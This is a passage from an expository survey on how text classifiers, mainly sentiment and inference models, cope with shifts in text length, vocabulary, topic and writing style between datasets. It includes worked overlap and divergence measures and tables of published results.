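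A sentiment classifier gives one label however long the review is, so it cannot fail by writing too much or too little. The translation results are therefore only indirect evidence about sentiment datasets. The string results are even less relevant. They belong with research on *length generalisation*, which typically trains a model on short problems, such as adding short numbers, and tests it on longer ones. Each extra digit in a sum requires another step, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong, whereas an extra sentence in a review may just repeat the verdict and make the review easier to classify.

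Sebők and colleagues ran a closer equivalent for classification. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, on three sets of 150,661 texts each, with almost the same mix of languages and text types. One set contained only texts under 512 tokens, one only longer texts, and one equal numbers of both. On 40,000 long documents, the model trained on short texts had an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.75 for the one trained on longer texts and 0.76 for the one trained on both. Training on short texts alone was clearly worse, but the loss was small compared with the collapse on strings. Some of the loss may be due to the amount of text, since 150,661 short documents contain far fewer words than the same number of long ones.

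### Length as a shortcut

Length can also predict the label. In SNLI, long hypotheses are more often neutral, and Ravuru and Srivastava found a similar association in MultiNLI for hypotheses more than one and a half times as long as their premise. Specialised collections can have much stronger cues. *Classifying long legal documents using short random chunks* (2025) describes a legal archive in which the median document has about 7 pages and the median expert opinion has 39. Legal experts said that length could help distinguish the document types.

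Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2023, *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*) came across the problem while trying to identify insurance claims that would become very expensive, because the files on such claims differ in length from those on ordinary claims. To study it, they created an extreme version with public data. They took a large set of Yelp reviews and kept, for training, only positive reviews of up to 127 tokens and negative reviews longer than that. They did the same with Amazon reviews at a threshold of 92 tokens, and fine-tuned RoBERTa on each set.

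In the altered data, length alone predicted every label, so a model could classify every training review correctly while ignoring the words. Both models classified every test review that followed this pattern correctly and every review that broke it incorrectly. RoBERTa can recognise sentiment, and reached 97.6% when trained on the unaltered Yelp data. RoBERTa-large and two other types of model, ELECTRA and BigBird, behaved almost identically on Yelp.

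In practice, the lengths of positive and negative texts overlap, so Baillargeon and Lamontagne varied the overlap and tried two remedies. The following table gives their results for Yelp. All figures except the overlap are accuracies in per cent, each from a single training run. The last two columns give accuracy on all test reviews after each remedy.

| Overlap in length | All test reviews | Reviews that follow the pattern | Reviews that break it | After removing examples | After rewriting examples |
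|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% (unaltered) | 97.6 | 98 | 97 | – | – |
| 80% | 94.4 | 99 | 89 | 98.1 | 86.6 |
| 50% | 74.6 | 99 | 43 | 97.8 | 73.9 |
| 25% | 64.5 | 100 | 19 | 97.5 | 79.1 |
| 0% | 56.0 | 100 | 0 | – | 69.0 |

The unaltered Yelp reviews contain only a weak length cue. The model trained with no length overlap between the classes labeled short reviews positive and long ones negative, which was correct for 56% of the full test set, not much better than chance. The risk is greater in datasets with a stronger length imbalance. A held-out split with no overlap would have shown 100% accuracy, yet the same classifier would label almost every SST sentence positive, because hardly any exceed 127 tokens, and most IMDb reviews negative.

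The natural link between sentence length and sentiment can also differ between datasets for the same task. In the patient feedback from *Mixed Feelings*, negative sentences are over a third longer than positive ones. In NoReC, a collection of Norwegian reviews that the same study uses for comparison, they are almost equal in length, at 18.2 and 18.6 tokens. A classifier that had learned to associate longer sentences with negative sentiment would not benefit from this on NoReC.

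The first remedy was to remove every training example outside the range of lengths that the two classes share. At 50% overlap, the positive reviews had fewer than 230 tokens and the negative ones more than 90, so only reviews between those lengths remained. This restored accuracy to about 98%, even though it discarded much of the data. It cannot work if the two classes have no lengths in common.

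The second was to rewrite examples. Baillargeon and Lamontagne lengthened short reviews by inserting words that RoBERTa predicted, and shortened long reviews by replacing pairs of neighbouring words with one predicted word. On Amazon, this improved accuracy by 3 to 10 points at every level of overlap. On Yelp, it helped at low overlap but lowered accuracy by almost 8 points at 80% overlap. The inserted words may have damaged some reviews or changed their sentiment. When both classes have enough texts of similar length, removing the other texts looks like the better choice.

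### Long inputs in newer models

Current language models can read hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a film review easily fits in their input. Researchers now mostly ask whether a model can still do a task when the input contains a lot of other text. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg ran an influential early test in *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024). They wrote true-or-false questions that required two facts, and placed those facts in texts of about 250 to 3,000 tokens. The average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4, fell from 92% to 68% as the texts got longer. Accuracy fell even when the extra text just repeated the relevant paragraphs, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less affected in that case.

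In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argued that length itself is harmful. They inserted up to 30,000 tokens between a problem's information and its question, then masked those tokens so the model could not attend to them. Two small open models still lost between 8 and 50 points, depending on the task. Commercial models, which they could test only with blank space as filler, were mostly more robust. GPT-4o lost 1 point on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 7 on school mathematics problems.

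Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes the masking result. Masking hides the words but keeps their position numbers, which leaves a gap that models never see in training. Liu asked small open models to find a code number in a long text. With 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text, one model was right at least 96% of the time, but when Liu masked the same text, accuracy fell to about 50%. Statements in the same format as the answer, some giving a different code for the same item, reduced accuracy to between 11% and 21% on texts of 8,000 tokens or more. But finding a number requires no reasoning, and Liu accepts that length may still matter for tasks that require it.

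Results on reasoning suggest that longer inputs can lower accuracy. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put passages from Shakespeare in front of olympiad mathematics problems. Accuracy fell for all five models, from a drop of 2.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 9.8 for gpt-oss-120b. The models also reasoned less; Qwen3.5-27B, for example, used 43% fewer tokens. The effect depends on the task as well as the model. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) increased the input from 256 to 2,048 tokens, and GPT-4.1 lost 6.5 points on questions with an answer in one passage but 27 on questions that require several facts. The 27-point drop is harder to interpret, because they kept only a short passage around each answer and may have cut out some of the other facts.

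Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, come closest to separating the two quantities that average length combines. They gave sixteen models lists of items to classify and count, for example by sentiment, using only items that every model classified correctly on its own. With 2,000 items, every model gave the right total less than 20% of the time. Adding irrelevant sentences to each item raised its average length from 136 to 326 tokens but hardly changed the success rate. The number of items mattered much more than their length. If this carries over to reviews, the number of opinions should matter more than the number of words. But an exact count is much harder to get right than an overall verdict, which can be correct even if a model misreads a few sentences.

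These studies mostly add thousands of tokens that are unrelated to the task. The extra 200 words in an IMDb review, compared with an SST sentence, are about the film and help determine the label. So length itself probably doesn't make the move from SST to IMDb difficult for recent models.

### Testing length on its own

Comparing accuracy on SST and IMDb cannot isolate the effect of length, because the writers and the labelling also differ. *Text Length Adaptation in Sentiment Classification* (2019) paired datasets of short and long reviews. Its film pair has the same problem, since the short texts are selected sentences from Rotten Tomatoes and the long texts are IMDb reviews. Its restaurant pair isolates length better because both parts come from Yelp, with the short part made up of reviews under 140 characters, but people who write short reviews may still differ from those who write long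 ones.

The simplest way to change length within a dataset is to truncate the texts. Testing a model on the first 50, 100 and 200 words of the same reviews keeps the writers and topics fixed. But it also removes any evidence at the end of the review. The first 50 words of the invented IMDb review contain only complaints, so a model that correctly called them negative would be marked wrong, because the label describes the full review. Testers can measure how often this happens by asking people to relabel the shortened texts. They can also keep the last 50 words instead of the first and compare the results.

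Sampling sentences at random avoids favouring the beginning or end of a text. Taking three sentences from each IMDb review changes the number of sentences but leaves the average sentence length about the same. Repeating the draw shows how much the prediction depends on which sentences the model receives. However, the sampled text is less coherent, since a sentence that starts with "But" or "She" may lose its meaning without the one before it, and the original label may again no longer fit.

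Matching controls for length without altering the texts. The tester selects reviews from both datasets so that the selections have the same distribution of lengths, then checks whether the gap in accuracy shrinks. The selections should match on both sentences per text and words per sentence, because matching on total words is not enough, as the 120-word example above shows. The proportion of positive reviews should also be the same at each length, or length will still predict the label. The main drawback is that the selected texts may be unusual for their dataset. An IMDb review as short as an SST sentence is not typical of IMDb, and SST has no text as long as an average IMDb review.

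Texts can also be lengthened. Levy and colleagues recommend keeping the relevant passages identical at every length, controlling where they appear, and adding only material that does not interfere with them. For reviews, that material could be neutral plot summary but not blank space. In Liu's test on MMLU, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered one small model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while ordinary irrelevant text lowered it only to 57.5%.

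Joining texts, as Variš and Bojar did, would increase the number of sentences without adding filler. Twelve positive sentences from SST make a text about as long as an IMDb review, but in the style of professional critics. If a classifier trained on single SST sentences classifies these texts well but fails on IMDb, length alone is unlikely to explain the failure. The joined text would be easier to classify than a real review in one respect, because all twelve sentences are positive. Mixing in negative sentences would make it more realistic, but the right label would then be uncertain.

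## Vocabulary

Two datasets can use very different words even when their texts are the same length. The invented reviews of the robbery film share only "a", "and", "that" and "to", which describe neither the film nor the writer's opinion. The critic writes "heist picture" where the viewer writes "robbery film". The critic's praise is "lean" and "sly", while the viewer's is "terrific", "fun" and "good".

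### Missing words, changed frequencies and changed sentiment

Vocabulary can differ between a source and a target dataset in three ways. Some words in the target may be missing from the source, as "sly" is missing from the viewer's review. Other words occur in both datasets but much more often in one, as "book" occurs more often in book reviews than in film reviews. A word may also express a different sentiment in each dataset.

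A common example of a word that changes sentiment is "unpredictable", which *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes as negative for a car's steering and positive for a film script. Whole sentences can also change sentiment. According to an earlier survey, *Sentiment Analysis* (2013), "Go read the book" is praise in a book review and criticism in a film review, although none of its words is positive or negative by itself.

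Much of the research on this problem uses product reviews. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, observed that people express sentiment differently in different domains. Their Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances became a standard test collection. *Learning Domain-Sensitive and Sentiment-Aware Word Embeddings* (2018) examined the same four product types and found that in book reviews "mysterious" is usually praise for the story, while in electronics reviews it typically describes a product that breaks down unpredictably. The paper's model estimates how likely a word is to have the same meaning and sentiment in two product types. For "lightweight", the probability was 0.70 for electronics and kitchen appliances, where it means "not heavy", but 0.24 for books and kitchen appliances.

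Words whose sentiment changes between domains are a particular problem for sentiment lexicons, which are lists of words marked as positive or negative. In *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2020) give the example of "crush", which is negative in one lexicon but positive in a review of a blender ("it does crush the ice!"). They note that classifiers don't have this problem when they are trained on labelled reviews of the same product they will be used on, because the labels reflect how reviewers of that product use each word. The problem returns when someone trains a classifier on reviews of one product and uses it on reviews of another.

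### How these changes affect different models

A *bag-of-words* model ignores word order and gives each word a single weight. In a linear version, the score of a text x is

score(x) = b + sum over words w of (count of w in x) × (weight of w)

where b is a constant, and a score above zero means "positive". A word missing from the source dataset has no weight, so the model ignores it. A word that was rare in the source has a weight based on few examples, and this unreliable weight matters more if the word is common in the target. Changed sentiment is worse, because the weight has the wrong sign. If "unpredictable" earned a positive weight in film reviews, each complaint about unpredictable steering makes a car review look more favourable.

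Words missing from the source dataset matter more when texts are short. In *Projecting Embeddings for Domain Adaptation* (Barnes, Klinger and Schulte im Walde, 2018), Amazon reviews contained 76 features on average and tweets only 17. If half were missing, a classifier would have 38 left for the average review but only eight or nine for the average tweet.

A model with *fixed word vectors* represents each word by a list of numbers learned from unlabelled text. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors, so if the labelled reviews contain "tedious" but not "tiresome", the model can still treat the two alike. This works only if the unlabelled text contains enough examples of the word. Barnes and colleagues had about 973,000 unlabelled book reviews but only 21,000 for electronics. In their vectors, the nearest neighbours of "conceit", an important word in book reviews, included "contrivance"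 and "pretentiously". The nearest neighbours of "indispensable", an important word in electronics reviews, included "non-western" and "career.this". Words with no vector received random numbers.

Better word vectors do not solve the problem of words whose sentiment changes between datasets, since "cold" has the same vector in a review of a fridge and a review of an actor's performance. Barnes and colleagues partly avoided this by learning separate vectors from Amazon reviews and tweets, then training a model to project both sets into a shared space. But they also trained the projections to bring each word's two vectors close together, which probably makes changes in sentiment harder to capture.

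Word vectors helped in some of their tests and hurt in another. A bag-of-words classifier trained on kitchen reviews had F1 scores of 51.8 and 54.2 on two sets of tweets, compared with 63.9 and 62.8 for their own model, which used word vectors. On electronics reviews, however, the bag-of-words classifier was more accurate, at 81.6% against 70.8%. Kitchen and electronics reviews use similar words, so the change of product type affects a bag-of-words model less, and the word vectors for both were poor because there were so few unlabelled reviews.

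BERT and most later language models split unfamiliar words into pieces. *Recognising Biomedical Names* (Dai, 2021) describes the method, which replaces a word outside the model's vocabulary with several shorter strings that are in it. A misspelling such as "unweildy" might become "un" and a few other fragments. The model can therefore represent any English word, though the fragments may reveal little about its meaning. These models also represent each piece differently depending on the surrounding text, so "cold" has a different representation beside "fridge" than beside "performance".

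Pretraining should therefore help more with missing words than with words whose sentiment changes. A word absent from SST-2 probably occurred many times in the pretraining text, and its representation will resemble those of words that SST-2 contains. Fine-tuning on "tedious" therefore also teaches the model something about "tiresome". Pretraining may also help the model distinguish a cold fridge from a cold performance, but film reviews provide no examples in which coldness is good, so the model may still treat "cold" as negative in a fridge review.

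This argument is based on how the models work, not on experimental results, and it applies best to small fine-tuned models. A current large language model with a few film reviews in its prompt very likely has enough general knowledge to recognise that a cold fridge is a good one, provided the text identifies the product.

### Coverage, Jaccard overlap and Jensen-Shannon divergence

The simplest measures of vocabulary difference compare lists of distinct words. Let V_S be the set of distinct words in the source dataset and V_T the set in the target. *Coverage* is the share of the target's vocabulary that also occurs in the source:

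coverage = |V_S ∩ V_T| / |V_T|

*Jaccard overlap* divides the same number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two datasets together:

J = |V_S ∩ V_T| / |V_S ∪ V_T|

The viewer's review has 109 distinct words, counting "8/10" as one, and the critic's has 14. They share four. Coverage is 4/14, or 29%, with the viewer's review as the source, and 4/109, or 3.7%, with the critic's as the source. Jaccard overlap is 4/119, or 3.4%, in either direction. Because coverage depends on the direction, *Predicting the Success of Domain Adaptation in Text Similarity* (Pogrebnyakov and Shaghaghian, 2021) used it in both directions.

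Neither coverage nor Jaccard overlap accounts for word frequency. If two datasets each contain only the words "film" and "book", both measures are 100%, even if "film" makes up 90% of one dataset and "book" makes up 90% of the other.

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares word frequencies instead. Let S and T now be the lists of word probabilities in the two datasets, and let M be their average, M = ½(S + T). Then

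JSD(S, T) = ½ KL(S‖M) + ½ KL(T‖M)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is

KL(P‖Q) = sum over words w of P(w) · log₂(P(w) / Q(w))

Words with P(w) = 0 contribute nothing. With base-2 logarithms, JSD is measured in bits and ranges from 0 for identical word frequencies to 1 for datasets with no words in common. The average M is needed because KL(S‖T) is infinite whenever a source word never occurs in the target.

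Take two tiny datasets that use only the words "the", "sly" and "popcorn", with these frequencies:

S = (0.5, 0.5, 0)
T = (0.5, 0, 0.5)
M = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25)

The divergence of S from M is

KL(S‖M) = 0.5 · log₂(0.5 / 0.5) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5

By symmetry, KL(T‖M) is also 0.5, so JSD = ½ · 0.5 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.5 bits. The same calculation gives about 0.53 bits for the datasets of "film" and "book", even though they have identical vocabularies.

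These measures cannot detect when a word's sentiment differs between datasets, because they ignore labels and context. If "unpredictable" is equally common in car reviews and film reviews, it adds nothing to the divergence, even though it may be a criticism of a car and praise for a film.

Wang and colleagues find such words without labels by looking at sentiment words that reviewers link together. In "efficient and quiet", the two adjectives probably express the same sentiment, while in "powerful but noisy" they probably express opposite ones. The program starts with each word's usual sentiment in a lexicon, then uses these links to revise the probability that the word is positive or negative in, say, fridge reviews. A word's change score is the revised probability that its sentiment is the opposite of the one in the lexicon. If the lexicon lists "cold" as negative and the revised probability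 that it is positive is 0.8, the score is 0.8. The method relies on most words keeping their usual sentiment, because those words provide the evidence about the ones that change.

### Dataset size, text length and stop words

Overlap counts also depend on how much text each dataset contains. Dai examined six large text collections as possible pretraining data and compared them with datasets for recognising names, most of them biomedical. Five of the collections had about 700 million words each, and the sixth, a set of hospital notes, had about 610 million. The following table compares the collections with SciERC, a dataset of articles on computer science, materials and physics. The last two columns count only nouns, verbs and adjectives.

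| Source | Distinct words (millions) | Coverage of SciERC | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes | 0.5 | 57.1% | 4.6% |
| Books | 0.5 | 70.2% | 4.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 1.0 | 67.4% | 3.9% |
| News | 2.1 | 77.7% | 2.2% |
| Wikipedia | 3.3 | 81.2% | 1.5% |
| PubMed (biomedical abstracts) | 4.2 | 84.1% | 1.6% |

The hospital notes cover the smallest share of SciERC's vocabulary but have the highest Jaccard overlap with it. They have the highest Jaccard overlap for eight of the nine target datasets, which Dai attributes to their small vocabulary. Jaccard overlap cannot exceed the target's vocabulary size divided by the source's, even if the source contains every target word. For example, a source with 100,000 distinct words that includes all 10,000 words of a target has 100% coverage but only 10% Jaccard overlap.

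Collections with larger vocabularies tend to have higher coverage, though size is not the only influence. For patients' forum posts about medicines, news had the highest coverage, at 85.6%, even though PubMed has twice as many distinct words. But all six collections covered between 78% and 86% of that dataset, so coverage hardly distinguished them.

Text length has a similar effect, because longer reviews add more words to a dataset. Yuan and colleagues' version of IMDb has about 5.8 million words of training text, while their version of SST has about 75,000. Even if critics and viewers wrote identically, SST would lack many of the rarer words in IMDb. Pogrebnyakov and Shaghaghian accounted for such differences by including the number of examples and the average text length, alongside coverage, as inputs to their prediction models. A simpler remedy is to draw the same number of words from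 each dataset before counting. Calculating the same measure between two random samples of one dataset also provides a baseline, since even these samples will have incomplete overlap and a divergence above zero.

Stop words, such as "the" and "to", can make datasets look more alike than they are. The two invented reviews share only stop words, so without them both coverage and Jaccard overlap would be zero. In large datasets, a few hundred stop words make little difference to counts of distinct words, but they make up a large part of running text, so they still affect Jensen-Shannon divergence. In the worked example, "the" accounts for half of each dataset. Removing it leaves only "sly" in one and only "popcorn" in the other, which doubles the divergence from 0.5 to 1 bit.

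Removing stop words can discard useful information. Many lists include "not", which can reverse the sentiment of a sentence, and pronouns such as "I" and "my", which help distinguish viewers' reviews from critics'. It is safest to report results with and without stop words.

Typing and formatting errors also inflate vocabularies. "Career.this" is two words with a missing space, but a program that splits text only at spaces counts it as a new word.

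### Product reviews, tweets and online abuse

Barnes and colleagues compared word frequencies in the four types of Amazon reviews and two sets of tweets, from the SemEval competitions of 2013 and 2016. The paper calls its Jensen-Shannon figures divergences, but it gives 1.000 for each dataset compared with itself, so higher must mean more similar. Kitchen reviews scored 0.741 with the 2013 tweets and 0.761 with the 2016 tweets, compared with 0.908 for kitchen and electronics reviews and 0.940 for book and DVD reviews. Of the four types of review, kitchen reviews were therefore the least similar to the tweets, but the two had more similar word frequencies than a divergence of 0.741 bits would suggest.

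If the figures are one minus the divergence, the divergences are about 0.26 and 0.24 bits. The paper does not explain the conversion, and its printed formula averages KL(S‖T) and KL(T‖S) without using M. That formula would give infinity for the worked example above. The comparison also uses only the 10,000 most frequent words that all the datasets share, so it measures differences in how often shared words occur but leaves out words missing from any of the datasets, including any hashtags and slang that never occur in product reviews. The figures therefore probably understate the difference in vocabulary.

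Williams, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *DoDo Learning*, tested whether vocabulary overlap between datasets is related to how well a model trained on one performs on another. They collected tweets addressed to four groups: male and female footballers, and male and female members of the UK parliament. Annotators labelled each tweet as positive, neutral, critical or abusive. Williams and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a successor to BERT, on 3,000 tweets about one group and tested it on each of the other three. Vocabulary overlap between the groups, measured by Jaccard similarity, correlated at 0.7 with the model's average F1 score on the unfamiliar group.

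The equal training sizes make this comparison fairer than many, but four groups give only twelve combinations of training and test data. These share six overlap values, because Jaccard overlap is the same in both directions. Much of the correlation may also reflect the division between footballers and politicians. Models transferred better between men and women in the same occupation, and the tweets sent to them also had more similar vocabularies. But tweets to the two occupations differed in other ways too. In random samples, more than half of the tweets to footballers were positive, compared with 5% to 7% of those to politicians, and the tweets to politicians were about 50% longer.

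Dice similarity, another measure of overlap, equals 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard overlap, so the two always rank pairs in the same order. Williams and colleagues found the same correlation with Dice similarity and took this as support for the result, but it adds little. Kullback-Leibler divergence, which uses word frequencies, is a better check, and its correlation with the F1 score was −0.66. *To Share or not to Share* (Lange, Strötgen and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT on tasks that label individual words and also found that vocabulary overlap was among the best guides to choosing a source dataset.

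## Topic and writing style

Much of the difference in vocabulary between two datasets comes from what their texts are about and how people wrote them. *Topic* is what a text is about. *Writing style* is how the author writes about it, which includes formality, grammar, expertise and the conventions of a medium such as a tweet, a letter or a phone call. The two invented reviews share a topic, the robbery film, but not a style. The critic's sentence has no main verb and never uses "I". The viewer uses "I" and contractions throughout and addresses the reader as "you". Keeping the critic's style and changing the topic might give this:

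> A snug, noisy ramen bar that trusts its broth and knows when to close.

People often disagree when applying such definitions. For *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) had three annotators label each of 9,100 sentences with one of 11 genres, meaning the purpose of the text, and a topic from the Dewey system that libraries use to arrange books. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was at most 0.53 for single sentences and 0.66 for longer passages. Datasets of single sentences, such as SST, are therefore especially hard to describe by genre and topic. For example, "I'd go again tomorrow" could come from a review of a film or a restaurant.

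### Why topic and style change together

A writer's style depends partly on the topic. Schoch, Du and Ji (2021), in *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets*, also list the writer's purpose and the relationship between writer and reader as influences. Collecting text from Twitter instead of a film site changes all three. Even two sets of restaurant reviews can differ in style if one site lets reviewers stay anonymous and the other shows their names, because named reviewers are under more social pressure.

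Changing a text's style can also change its content. Schoch and colleagues give the example of rewriting an expert's text for lay readers, which can keep the overall meaning but usually loses some detail.

Style is also hard to separate from vocabulary, so a low word overlap between two datasets doesn't prove that their topics differ. Schoch and colleagues examined datasets that pair each sentence with a version in another style, which keeps the topic the same. The average Jaccard overlap was only 8% between lines of Shakespeare and their modern English versions, and about 45% between informal Yahoo Answers posts and their formal rewrites.

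They also trained simple classifiers to tell the two styles in each dataset apart. With a full set of linguistic features, including grammar, readability and sentence length, the classifiers were 76% accurate on Shakespeare and 81% on formality. With only the words, they were 72% accurate on both, and with only sentence length, at most 57%. Much of the style that a classifier can detect is thus in the choice of words, so a measure of vocabulary difference will also pick up some of the difference in style.

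### Features that predict the label and features that do not

The division into semantic and background features in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* predicts when a change of topic or style should matter. The paper treats a text as two separate lists of features, φ_s (semantic) and φ_b. If the two are independent within each class, Bayes' rule gives

P(Y | X) ∝ P(φ_b | Y) · P(φ_s | Y) · P(Y)

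where ∝ means "is proportional to". Background features are equally common in every class, so P(φ_b | Y) is the same for "positive" and "negative" and cancels out:

P(Y | X) ∝ P(φ_s | Y) · P(Y)

If "broth" occurs in 2% of positive restaurant reviews and 2% of negative ones, the word doesn't help predict the label, and a perfect classifier would ignore it. The classifier would be just as accurate when the topic changed from broth to film plots, provided that the semantic features kept their meaning.

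The paper's results on sentiment come close to this ideal. A RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on SST-2 was 93.8% accurate there and 94.4% accurate on Yelp, although the two datasets differ in topic, style and length. Scoring each text by its probability under a language model trained on SST-2's text separated the datasets with an AUC of 0.99. The classifier's confidence separated them with an AUC of only 0.58, because it was nearly as high on Yelp as on SST-2.

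The match is worse for inference. The paper also describes the difference between SNLI and MultiNLI as mainly a background shift, but a model trained on SNLI scored 90.1% on SNLI and 77.9% on MultiNLI. Part of that drop is because MultiNLI is harder. Even a model trained on MultiNLI scored only 84.8% on it, but that is still about 7 points higher than the model trained on SNLI.

One reason for such gaps is that a background feature can predict the label in a particular dataset. In Williams and colleagues' random samples, for example, tweets to footballers were far more often positive than tweets to politicians. If a developer combined the samples, tweets containing the word "goal" would be more likely to be positive, even when the word expressed no opinion. "Goal" would count as a semantic feature under the paper's definition. A classifier that learned this association would have trouble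 with a dataset of complaints about football.

The paper found a similar problem with HANS, a set of inference examples in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but often does not follow from it. Shared words are a useful sign of entailment in MultiNLI, so a model trained on MultiNLI was confidently wrong on many HANS examples. The paper classes HANS as a background shift, a change in features supposedly irrelevant to the label, because its sentences follow fixed templates. But the model had learned to treat one of those features, the shared words, as evidence for the label.

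Many words also belong to both groups. "Soggy" indicates both that a review is probably about food and that the writer didn't enjoy it. The paper acknowledges that it treats the groups as separate for simplicity.

### Topics within one website

The easiest way to change the topic without changing much else is to stay on one website. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on Yelp reviews of restaurants serving one cuisine and tested them on the other three. RoBERTa's accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

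| Trained on | American | Chinese | Italian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 93.0 | 90.8 | 91.8 | 93.4 |
| Chinese | 92.4 | 92.4 | 92.6 | 92.2 |
| Italian | 92.0 | 92.4 | 94.2 | 92.2 |
| Japanese | 91.0 | 92.4 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 0.9 points across the twelve changes of cuisine. Even the largest drop, 2.2 points, may be due to chance. Hendrycks and colleagues probably used 500 test reviews per cuisine, since all but one of the accuracies they report for these reviews are multiples of 0.2. With test sets of that size, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two accuracies is about 3.4 points.

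Older models' scores fell further. A bag-of-words model lost 2.5 points on average, and 7.6 when trained on Italian restaurants and tested on Chinese ones. A model that averaged fixed word vectors lost 9.9 points when trained on American restaurants and tested on Chinese ones.

This test holds the website and the labelling method fixed, and probably most of the style. But it changes the topic only slightly, because diners at every kind of restaurant write about the food, the service and the price, and can call all three "terrific" or "disappointing".

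Hendrycks and colleagues tested larger changes of topic using Amazon reviews. They took 50,000 reviews from each of seven categories, five of clothing and two of entertainment, and trained BERT to predict the number of stars. A model trained on men's, women's or baby clothing did well on the other two, but BERT struggled when trained on baby clothing and tested on music. They describe such an extreme shift as closer to domain adaptation, the separate problem of preparing a model for a particular new kind of text.

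Predicting stars is also harder than predicting "positive" or "negative". A model might recognise that a music review is favourable but give it four stars instead of five, because music fans and parents may use the scale differently. The two groups probably also write differently, so using reviews from a single website controls for style less well when the topics are very different.

### Speech, letters and news

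To test the effect of style, Hendrycks and colleagues used MultiNLI, which labels its examples by genre. They trained models on transcribed telephone conversations and tested them on letters and on transcribed face-to-face conversations. RoBERTa's scores differed little, at 89.6% on telephone conversations, 90.0% on letters and 89.4% on face-to-face conversations, even though letters are usually planned and telephone speech is full of false starts and repetitions. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored 1.9 points lower on letters and 1.4 points lower on face-to-face conversations than on telephone conversations.

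The genres in the test differ less than their names suggest, because only the premises come from conversations or letters. Crowdworkers wrote all the hypotheses, so half of each example stays in much the same style, and the cues that Gururangan and colleagues found in the hypotheses carry over between genres. The result is good evidence that RoBERTa can handle premises in another style, but weaker evidence about datasets in which all the text changes. The topic presumably changed along with the style, so a model would have needed to handle both changes.

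A shared genre does not guarantee good results either. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested models on rating how similar two sentences are in meaning, with sentences from two news sources and two caption sources. Scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Trained on | Tested on | Same source | Other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | News paraphrases | 91.3 | 75.5 |
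| News paraphrases | News headlines | 86.8 | 83.9 |
| Image captions | Video captions | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Video captions | Image captions | 94.9 | 90.4 |

RoBERTa's score fell by almost 16 points from headlines to paraphrases, although both sources are news. An older model based on fixed word vectors fell from 66.2 to −1.9, so its ratings no longer had any useful relation to the human ones.

RoBERTa scored only 86.8 on the paraphrase data even after training on it, so part of its drop is due to the difficulty of that data. Two properties that the word "news" doesn't describe may help explain the remaining gap of 11.3 points. One is style, because headlines are short and often leave out articles and verbs. The other is how the builders chose the sentence pairs. If most pairs in a collection already have similar meanings, a model has to rank pairs by small differences, and the correlation can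 fall even if its errors are no larger.

### Rewriting sentences in another style

All these comparisons use different texts, so the topic and difficulty can change with the style. Rewriting the same texts in a new style avoids much of this problem. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, did this with the 872 sentences in SST-2's development set. Two versions changed only individual words. One added misspellings and extra spaces, and the other substituted Shakespearean words, such as "doth" for "do". For the other versions, a paraphrasing model rewrote each sentence as a tweet or in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible or Romantic poetry. A "close" rewrite always used the model's most probable next word, while a "free" one sometimes used less probable words and moved further from the original.

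Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) later used *aiXamine*, a platform for testing language models, to test newer models on the rewritten sentences. Neither evaluation gave the models any examples in these tests. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.65 | 94.38 | – | – |
| Misspellings and spaces | 87.39 | 93.81 | 92.89 | 94.50 |
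| Shakespearean words | 83.26 | 92.66 | 90.14 | 93.58 |
| Tweet, close | 82.00 | 90.37 | 90.37 | 92.32 |
| Tweet, free | 80.96 | 90.60 | 89.56 | 90.83 |
| Shakespeare, close | 80.05 | 89.11 | 88.30 | 90.02 |
| Shakespeare, free | 64.56 | 83.14 | 82.34 | 85.21 |
| Bible, close | 70.99 | 84.52 | 84.29 | 85.44 |
| Bible, free | 63.07 | 83.14 | 81.31 | 83.49 |
| Poetry, close | 68.58 | 86.01 | 84.52 | 86.35 |
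| Poetry, free | 69.27 | 85.78 | 85.78 | 86.93 |

GPT-3.5's score fell by over 25 points on the free rewrites in Biblical style, and GPT-4's fell by 11. Both models scored almost as well on misspelled text as on the originals. *DecodingTrust* concludes that less common styles lower scores more.

The test gives each rewrite the same label as the original sentence, but the rewrites do not always keep the meaning. Deniz and colleagues print the rewrites of one positive sentence, which calls a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women". The free Shakespeare version calls it "a soberly sad look on young women", which could easily be a criticism. The close Bible version turns "laced with humor" into "a few touches of the lace of the skirt", and the close poetry version omits the verdict. It would be correct to find no clear opinion in the poetry version, but the test still labels it "positive".

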